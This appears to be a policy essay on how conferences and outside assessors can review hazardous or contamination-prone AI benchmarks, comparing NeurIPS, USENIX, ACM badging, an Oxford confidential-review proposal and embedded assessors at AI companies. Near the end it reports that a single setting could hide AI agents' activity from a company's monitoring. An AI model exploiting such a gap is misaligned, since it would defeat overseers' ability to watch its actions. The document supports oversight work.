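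The conditions on gating seem to address a different worry, that a group could get credit for a dataset and then use an application form to keep rivals from checking or using it. This is a real risk, and an owner who cites biosecurity when refusing access would be hard to contradict.

The history of Humanity's Last Exam also supports the organisers. Outsiders found faults in its answer key that two rounds of expert review had missed, and they could do this only because the questions were public. Conference reviewers would probably have missed the faults too, because most are AI researchers, not chemists or biologists, and in 2026 NeurIPS gave its reviewers four weeks to review all their assigned papers.

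These reasons justify showing a benchmark to reviewers more strongly than they justify showing it to everyone. NeurIPS accepts elsewhere that some material needs controls. In the code of ethics in its main-track handbook, it asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that allow controlled use. NeurIPS also recommends stronger protection for more sensitive data. The track's reviewing guidelines include a test of child-safety guardrails that seems to lack appropriate gating as an example of a paper that may need an ethics review. So authors can face objections for sharing too freely as well as for sharing too little.

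### The main track and the security conferences

NeurIPS is more lenient in its main track, which covers AI research in general. Every paper there includes a checklist. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public test of privacy and security advice, reprints the checklist with its answers. One question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. "No" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers may not reject a paper simply for leaving out code unless the code is central to the contribution, "e.g., for a new open-source benchmark". Authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. For a closed model, giving registered users access can be enough.

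This is little help to a paper that introduces a new benchmark, because the questions and harness are central to the paper. NeurIPS tells authors to choose a track by their main contribution and does not let them switch later. The main track is more useful to researchers who need a hazardous test only as supporting evidence. For example, a paper on a new unlearning method could report results on WMDP, which anyone can check, and add a private pathogen test as a second measure.

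Computer-security conferences, whose authors often handle working attacks, have rules that suit hazardous material better. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised on July 7, covers the USENIX Security Symposium of August 2027. Every paper must have an appendix that lists its artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't provide them. USENIX expects authors to publish the artifacts on acceptance but recognises that some can't be public because of licences, "adversarial risk" or harm to the people studied. It asks authors to show reviewers even those artifacts if at all possible and to state which ones will stay private, and it makes acceptance conditional on publishing the rest.

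For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX named zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has fixed, among the artifacts that authors might have to withhold, but it still expected them to share the rest. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* required authors to justify any omission when they submitted the paper, so that reviewers could judge the reason. The template for ACM CCS, another leading security conference, similarly lists responsible disclosure and the risks of releasing attack methods as possible justifications.

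| | NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets, 2026 | NeurIPS main track, 2026 | USENIX Security, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers need | The data, and the code for anything meant to be run | A reasonable way to reproduce the results | The artifacts, or an explanation of why the authors can't submit them |
| What authors must publish on acceptance | All data and code except a minor held-out set | Code if it is central to the contribution | Every submitted artifact that can be public |
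| Reasons for withholding that the organisers name | Contamination, for the held-out set; the public good, for gating | None in particular | Licences, adversarial risk, harm to the people studied |

USENIX separates what reviewers see from what the public sees, and lets authors decide for each artifact. But it doesn't define adversarial risk, so a benchmark's owner can exaggerate it, and reviewers may not understand the danger any better than the owner does. Its examples also leave out contamination, although the list isn't exhaustive. USENIX considers only papers with a clear application to computer security or privacy, so a paper on a biological virus test would have to be submitted elsewhere.

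### The 300-item test under these rules

Suppose the university group submits the yeast version of its troubleshooting test to the Evaluations and Datasets track. It can comply easily by releasing the 200 shared items with their answer key, rubrics and harness, and by describing the 100 held-out items in the paper. Because reviewers will see only the 200 shared items, the paper's main claims should rest on those.

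The group still has to choose a hosting site carefully. Under its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS accepts data on Hugging Face or OpenML only if it is public at submission. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle let authors keep the data private and send reviewers a preview link. If the group uses one of these two sites and NeurIPS rejects the paper, the 200 items will not have been on the open web, so the group can submit them to another conference without that source of contamination. The group should also correct its answer key before the deadline, since NeurIPS may remove a paper if later changes to the data invalidate the reviews.

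If a benchmark about a dangerous virus is kept fully private, reviewers can't open the files, the paper has no public part to serve as its main contribution, and the group has nothing to publish by the camera-ready deadline. Sending reviewers a preview link to all 300 items would solve only the first problem. Even if the paper got excellent reviews, NeurIPS could remove it when the items weren't published by the deadline.

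The group could instead propose gated access. It has a good argument that restricting a pathogen test serves the public good, but the requirement to admit a large section of the public is much harder to meet. PhysioNet can admit anyone who has learned the rules because its gate is meant to make users treat patients' data properly. A gate for the virus test must keep some people out, and an attacker can pass a training course. If the group checked each applicant's identity and purpose and admitted a few dozen teams, it could hardly call them a large section of the public. The checks would also slow access, and few university groups can promise to run them for many years.

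NeurIPS doesn't specify how large the section must be. Its child-safety example shows that it expects some safety tests to have restricted access, so the track's chairs might accept an access procedure open to every qualified biosecurity researcher. The group should ask them well before the deadline.

A safer plan is to make the harmless items the main contribution. The group could publish 200 yeast items and compare models' scores on them with their scores on 100 private virus items, much as Li and colleagues did with WMDP's private questions. Reviewers could check the yeast results in full but would have to take the virus results on trust, so the paper could make only modest claims about pathogens.

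If the 300 items were about software flaws, the group would do better to submit to USENIX Security, where it could show reviewers everything, publish the task descriptions and most of the harness, and withhold working attacks on unfixed flaws.

NeurIPS also has a competition track, where private test items are normal. Under the track's guidelines, reviewers consider whether the rules for held-out components are clear and whether the organisers have guarded against contamination and gaming. The group could run the yeast test as a competition and return scores from its own server. A competition would be a bad idea for the virus test, because it would give people a reason to build models that score highly.

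### Anonymous reviewers and vetted access

Even if NeurIPS accepted restricted access to the virus test, reviewers couldn't be vetted, because they would have to give the authors their names. NeurIPS suggests that authors send reviewers a private preview link, or create an account with permission to view the data and share its login. Authors can send the details through OpenReview, the conference's submission website, in a message that only the reviewers can see.

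Both methods protect the reviewers' anonymity but give up most of the controls that vetted access provides. The group doesn't know who has the login or whether a reviewer has passed it on. With one shared copy, it can't trace a leak to a particular reader. The best remaining clue would be a log of the computers that opened the file, but USENIX forbids links that track visitors, and NeurIPS warns reviewers that links may record their IP addresses. The concern is reasonable because authors could use such a log to identify a critical reviewer, but without the log, the owner of a hazardous test loses one of the few ways to notice misuse.

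Authors at NeurIPS are normally anonymous too, and a gated page on a university's server reveals where they work. NeurIPS solves this half of the problem by allowing single-blind review, in which reviewers may know who the authors are, when authors can't make a dataset anonymous for scientific or ethical reasons. It gives gated hosting by an institution as an example.

The conference knows the reviewers' names, so it could vet them itself and tell the authors only that they had passed, but the names may not be the reviewers' own. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 fake profiles of reviewers and of the people who oversee them. Dishonest researchers had signed up under other people's names to write favourable reviews of their own papers. All 94 profiles had working email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities.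 In many cases the impostor had used an ordinary university service to create an extra address that resembled someone else's name.

OpenReview automatically activates new profiles that have an institutional address, while profiles without one may wait up to two weeks for a check. The impostors had institutional addresses, which get less scrutiny. Shah and colleagues consider it "practically unfeasible" at present to verify reviewers' identities online, given how many reviewers there are.

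They found few cases compared with the thousands of people who review for a large conference, and the impostors wanted good reviews, not data. But someone could use the same method to get a private pathogen test, because reviewers can say which papers they want to review. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer controls the account or email address behind their earlier publications, and note that some conferences assign papers partly at random. For a single hazardous benchmark, the organisers could also phone the few reviewers at their workplaces.

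### How many people see a submission

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reports in its 2026 retrospective that it had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per submission. At NeurIPS, an area chair and a senior area chair also have access to each paper, and ethics reviewers may join them. A private benchmark would therefore reach six or more people whom its owner had not chosen.

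NeurIPS forbids all of them from discussing a submission with outsiders, sharing its code or using its contents in their own work. They also may not ask a student or colleague to help with the review. Penalties for misconduct can be severe, but the rules work only if people follow them or someone notices a violation.

Owners worried about contamination also have reason to be wary of reviewers, because some reviewers build models professionally. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in machine-learning conferences, and 22.7% of those who gave an affiliation worked in industry. NeurIPS keeps a paper from reviewers who share a recent employer with its authors, but this rule does not exclude employees of the companies whose models the paper tests.

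### What OpenReview can restrict

OpenReview can limit who reads a paper, a review or a comment, and each conference chooses its own settings. As Rao and colleagues explain, ICLR publishes every manuscript on submission and all the reviews later. NeurIPS publishes accepted papers with their reviews and author discussions, and lets authors decide whether to make rejected ones public. The International Conference on Machine Learning kept all reviews private until 2025.

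A benchmark's owner should never put hazardous items in an ICLR submission, even in an appendix. The risk at NeurIPS is easier to overlook because it comes from the reviews, which NeurIPS publishes if it accepts the paper. A reviewer who thinks the answer key is wrong about an item will naturally quote the item, so the owner should ask reviewers at the outset to refer to items by number.

In the Evaluations and Datasets track, authors submit a link to data stored on another site, so OpenReview's permissions don't cover the benchmark files. Neither site can recall a file that a reviewer has downloaded.

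According to ICLR's official account, the organisers learned on the morning of November 27, 2025 that a flaw in OpenReview's permissions let people see the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's papers, and the data was circulating online. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair.

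ICLR's later retrospective says the flaw had existed for three weeks. The organisers had received reports that people might have exploited it from as early as November 11. Some other conferences were less affected. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on ACL Rolling Review's computational linguistics papers as very minor. ACL Rolling Review replaced the chairs of nine papers because their identities had leaked. NeurIPS warned in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that anyone who exploited or shared the leaked names would face penalties.

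The official accounts describe a leak of identities, not private files, so the incident doesn't show that OpenReview would have exposed a confidential benchmark. But leaked identities could still put a benchmark at risk. If only six people hold a pathogen test, an attacker who learns their names knows whom to bribe or threaten.

Kohler (2026) reports in *Security notice 202601* that on January 16 an attacker downloaded the PDFs and attachments of about 500 CCS 2026 submissions from HotCRP, the submission system that CCS and USENIX Security use. A flaw dating from October let any author download other authors' documents, although an attacker could not target a particular paper. Kohler fixed the flaw and found no sign of bulk downloads from other conferences.

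The theft may have exposed data on other sites as well as the papers, because CCS tells authors in its template to explain in an appendix how reviewers can get each artifact, with anonymous links or credentials where needed. Kohler doesn't say whether anyone followed such links. USENIX also asks authors to put links in the paper, and in its first review cycle for 2027 those links must work from late August until mid-December. The owner of a hazardous test should encrypt the files and send the password separately, if the conference offers a private channel for it.

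### Reviewers' use of AI tools

A reviewer can also leak a test by pasting it into a chatbot. The Evaluations and Datasets track bans reviewers from using any language model or AI agent, while the competition track permits tools that keep submissions confidential. In the main track, NeurIPS planned a 2026 experiment in which reviewers could use a model built into OpenReview for some papers, if both the reviewers and the papers' authors consented. The experimenters planned to log everything the reviewers typed and the model's answers, without names. An owner who had submitted private test items should have refused consent, because the log would have become another copy of them.

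Bans on AI tools are hard to enforce. ICLR, which allowed reviewers to use the tools if they disclosed it, ran two detection programs on all its reviews and told area chairs when both flagged a review as entirely AI-written. ICLR describes the accuracy of such programs as "far from perfect". The programs also examine only the finished review, so they can't detect that a reviewer asked a chatbot whether an answer in the key is right and then wrote the review by hand. An AI researcher who has to judge a virology test would obviously be tempted to do this. It is worse than an ordinary test run because the chatbot's provider receives the reference answer along with the question.

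Taken literally, the ban in the Evaluations and Datasets track would also stop a reviewer from trying the benchmark on a model. NeurIPS presumably doesn't intend that, since it asks reviewers to verify that submitted code runs. The owner can make the check safer by supplying a small open model that runs on the reviewer's computer, so the items don't go to a provider.

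## Confidential peer review for evidence that cannot be published

In confidential review, qualified reviewers examine unpublished evidence that they have promised to keep secret, and they publish only their verdict.

Ordinary peer reviewers promise secrecy too, but readers can usually check the evidence once a paper is published. After a confidential review, readers can't check the evidence, so they have to rely on the reviewers' judgement. A safety audit is broader than a confidential review because auditors examine a company's systems and practices, whether or not it has written a paper about them, while a confidential reviewer checks only whether the evidence supports a paper's claims.

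### ACM's badges

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the papers of many computing conferences, awards separate badges for publishing a paper's artifacts and for having them reviewed. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a paper earns "Artifacts Available" if its authors put the files in a permanent public archive, even if nobody has evaluated them. It earns "Artifacts Evaluated" if independent reviewers have audited the files, which need not be published. A paper on a private pathogen test could therefore, in principle, earn "Artifacts Evaluated" without "Artifacts Available". A third badge, "Results Validated", means that another team has obtained the main results. These rules come from an older version of the policy, but ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* describes the later changes as minor. The 2026 *Call for Artifacts* from SPLASH, a programming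 conference that uses the badges, lists benchmarks among the artifacts that authors can submit.

ACM also lets authors leave out proprietary components if they document them and supply proxies for proprietary data. A proxy is of limited use for a hazardous test, because a substitute question about yeast can show how the test is marked but not whether the answers to its virus questions are right. Guidelines from cTuning (2020) describe a better arrangement for exceptional cases, in which reviewers get remote access to the authors' machine and the authors send the login privately to the committee's chairs.

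The choice of reviewers is a bigger obstacle. The organisers of OSDI 2020, a computer systems conference, picked 40 self-nominated early-career researchers and graduate students, according to sysartifacts. That is a sensible way to check that software runs, but few benchmark owners would show 40 volunteers the answer key to a test about dangerous viruses. A badge can also hide weak research. Zilberman and Moore warn in *Thoughts about Artifact Badging* that badges focused on whether others can reuse an artifact may miss limitations in the evaluation.

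### The Oxford proposal

In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford proposed a system of confidential review for AI safety papers (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, is addressed to one conference, but they hope others will follow. No conference is known to have adopted the proposed tiers, panel or labels. Some existing rules are similar to parts of the proposal, such as USENIX Security's requirement that authors explain what they withhold.

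The proposal covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. It doesn't cover a score alone unless researchers use it to argue for such a claim. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that the proposal covers any paper reporting an evaluation of a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It is therefore unclear whether the rules would apply to a paper that introduces a pathogen benchmark and only ranks models.

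Authors would first list their safety claims. For each claim, they would identify the artifacts needed to check it, request a disclosure tier and describe the uncertainty. They would also say which model version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which other components, such as monitoring, were running.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
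|---|---|---|---|
| T1: public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data or proxies, and the model version, to everyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| T2: controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | The evidence to a panel or approved auditors; a summary and the reasons for redactions to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
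| T3: restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody outside can examine the evidence | Background only |

The central rule is that authors must weaken a claim if no outsider can examine the evidence for it. They may keep the claim as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. A paper whose main result depends on such a claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

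A panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms would examine T2 evidence on a host's secure system. One specialist would be enough if the evidence contained nothing about weapons, cyberattacks, deception or thresholds for systemic risk. The host would know the authors' names, but the panel would receive the files without them. For each paper, the panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with its assessment, any caveats, and the names of the host and any members who had stood aside.

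The hosts would be national AI safety institutes, secure academic laboratories, and independent evaluators such as the Center for AI Safety and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. NeurIPS's senior programme committee would match each paper to a host by subject, so a paper on a pathogen test would go to an institute equipped for chemistry and biology.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would phase this in over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add only the inventory, as five questions on its existing checklist. In the second year, the panel would take at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who justified their tier poorly would have to revise. If they refused a change of tier, the conference would mark down the claim. If they had requested T2 in bad faith, it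 would reject the paper without a full review.

### Are the weightiest claims the least reproducible?

The case for the proposal rests on what Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, they argue, researchers have to disclose more when they claim more, but in AI safety the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They contrast image-recognition results, which come with public code and a fixed test set, with a company's conclusion that its model poses little systemic risk, which outsiders can hardly trace to any method.

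This ranking is their own judgement, informed by ratings of company transparency but not by a count of papers. As independent evidence, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 public claims by 12 makers of AI models and found only 21% directly verifiable. But that figure covers claims about both performance and safety, so it doesn't show that higher-stakes claims are harder to verify. Low-stakes results are also hard to reproduce, because Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from nearly all the published scores they collected. It is therefore plausible but unproven that higher-stakes claims have weaker evidence. The central rule does not depend on this, because a claim used to justify releasing a model needs checkable evidence even if claims about image recognition are no better supported.

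### The 300-item test in each tier

Suppose the university group's 300 items are all about a dangerous virus. The group decides in advance that a score of 60% would be concerning, and a model then scores 45%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 51%. The group's paper might contain these three sentences.

| Sentence | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 45% on our 300 items." | Stays | Stays | Stays as background |
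| "The model is below our level of concern." | Stays | Stays, limited to the version and conditions tested | Goes |
| "This result supports releasing the model." | Stays if reviewers find the evidence sufficient | Stays with the panel's caveats | Goes |

The items are too hazardous for T1, though the group could still publish its general marking scale and most of its harness. Under T3, the paper would lose its main result. T3 would also be hard to justify, because several specialists have already written and reviewed the items, and a few more could presumably read them. Export law might justify T3 if some panel members were foreign nationals.

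In the remaining case, T2, the panel might change the second sentence. If it found that 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, and the model had received no credit for those items, the model's score on the remaining items would be 53%, with an interval extending up to 59%. The panel would know the error rate only roughly, so the group should write "probably below".

The tiers work less well for a test whose only risk is contamination. Taken literally, T1 would require the group to publish even the held-out items of its yeast test, because contamination is not among the listed risks. The single-reviewer route might solve this, because Vishwarupe and colleagues intend it partly for large prompt sets without hazardous content.

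### Are there enough qualified and independent reviewers?

Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to do the reviewing and that many of them have links to the companies. They would bar academics who had received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years. Members would also stand aside if they had written a paper with the authors under review in the previous five years, held a significant stake in those authors' organisation or had close family working there.

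These rules are reasonable, but they shrink an already small pool of reviewers, and that pool lacks the people most needed to review a pathogen test. Academics on the panel would have to work on machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory, so a university virologist would not qualify. The panel might therefore be able to assess the test's statistics but not its answer key. NeurIPS could easily fix this by admitting biologists.

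Vishwarupe and colleagues also budget only 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel. Checking all 300 items at ten minutes each would take one specialist 50 hours. At the same pace, three specialists could each recheck the same random sample of 60 items in 30 hours altogether, which would leave some time for the rest of the evidence.

Keeping the panel independent is harder than the conflict rules suggest. The proposal's main text limits the panel to academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also admits researchers from evaluators such as METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

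Such ties don't prove bias, but the proposed rules don't cover friendships or future jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer's competitors, and note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The proposal could add a similar wait for reviewers who want to join the company under review. The Center for AI Safety helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, so it should not host a review of that test or its rivals.

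### Would secrecy agreements hold?

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the possible objection that sensitive evidence can't be released at all by saying that neither T2 nor T3 requires publication. This is correct, but showing the evidence to a panel still creates a risk of leaks. They acknowledge this risk and would manage it with conflict-of-interest rules, fixed terms and access logs.

Each panel member would sign a secrecy agreement with NeurIPS and the host. Such an agreement can bind volunteers as well as employees, and members might receive a fee. The agreement would mainly deter leaks, since it can't undo them. The ban on local copies and the host's access logs would protect the files more than the agreement would, although a member could still photograph the screen. This arrangement is much safer than sending a link to six or more anonymous reviewers.

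The host itself can be a target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A court can also order disclosure despite a secrecy agreement. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

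Vishwarupe and colleagues cite medical ethics boards and classified peer review to show that experts can examine sensitive evidence without releasing it. These examples do show that confidential review is possible, but they rely on established procedures and institutions. They therefore support hosting such reviews at a government institute more strongly than at a university laboratory that has never handled such files.

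### What a panel's approval tells readers

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what readers gain when an outsider sees secret evidence, although they are about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about biology. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

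*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two, so METR's partial disagreement was useful to them even without the evidence behind it.

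A reviewer's conclusion is harder to judge when readers cannot see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR still told readers which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a conference panel should do the same.

An invented example in the Oxford paper shows how a panel could approve a claim too readily. The claim is that a model is below a weapons-related threshold, and the panel finds it "adequately supported". But the AI judge that marked the answers disagreed with human markers on about 8% of a sample of 200, and the claim's authors had not allowed for this when they compared the score with the threshold. If the score was close to the threshold, those errors could reverse the conclusion. The panel should have made the authors redo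 the calculation before approving it.

Panel members would sign by role, so readers would not know whether a virologist had read the virus questions. Publishing the members' names would expose them to attackers, but the panel could publish their fields of expertise.

Readers might also mistake the label "Confidentially Reviewed" for a safety certificate. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that NeurIPS would vouch only for the evidence behind a claim, not for the model's safety. The distinction is right, but readers can't infer it from a two-word label, so anyone who quotes the label should also quote the panel's caveats.

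They also consider the objection that reproducing a test has little value because models behave differently in real use. They reply that authors must state the conditions they tested and limit their claims to those conditions. This is a good answer if reviewers enforce the requirement, because it stops authors from presenting an offline result as a finding about the released product.

### Would companies publish elsewhere?

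Companies may not need NeurIPS to influence governments, and stricter rules may drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators treat peer-reviewed findings differently from other claims. They add that if a company cannot satisfy even T2, readers learn something about its claim.

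This is their weakest reply. Anthropic made its decision on its CB-1 threshold, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Critical cyber capability, without a conference. Conference review can also be too slow, since it usually takes months and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after giving SecureBio access to it. And a company's refusal is hard to interpret, because the company may be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding a weak result.

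The rules would therefore bind university groups and nonprofits more than the largest companies. They could still help, because these groups write many of the tests that companies use. A benchmark also outlasts the models it tests, so a panel that checked an answer key once would make every later score more trustworthy. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the panel to judge claims about models, but it would probably be more useful for reviewing the tests.

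### Assessors inside the company

Companies have started to admit outside reviewers on terms the companies set. Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems, staff and records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announces such access for a team from METR. Anthropic explains that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

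| | Proposed NeurIPS panel | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | The evidence the authors submit | Internal systems, staff and records, within agreed limits |
| Who selects them | The conference | The company and the evaluator |
| Time available | 40 to 60 hours per paper | Weeks or months |
| What the public gets | A short statement with the paper | A report, often after redactions |

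The main advantage of embedded assessors is that they can look for evidence nobody has offered them. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could hide AI agents' activity from the company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. A panel that reads only what authors submit would probably have missed it. Embedded assessors may also have far more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.

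However, the company controls the arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

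*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which also allow Apollo to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

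*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The lack of redactions is reassuring about this review, but readers might never learn of one that a company had vetoed. Under the Oxford proposal, authors could appeal the panel's choice of tier but could not edit the panel's statement, though they could presumably withdraw the paper.

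For the 300-item test, embedded assessors could learn things that a panel could not, such as which version of a model a company had tested and whether the company had trained on the shared items. They would still need virologists to judge the answer key. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, not biology. Anthropic also lists SecureBio among its evaluators. SecureBio has the necessary biologists, but it would be checking its own answer key on several of the best-known biology tests.
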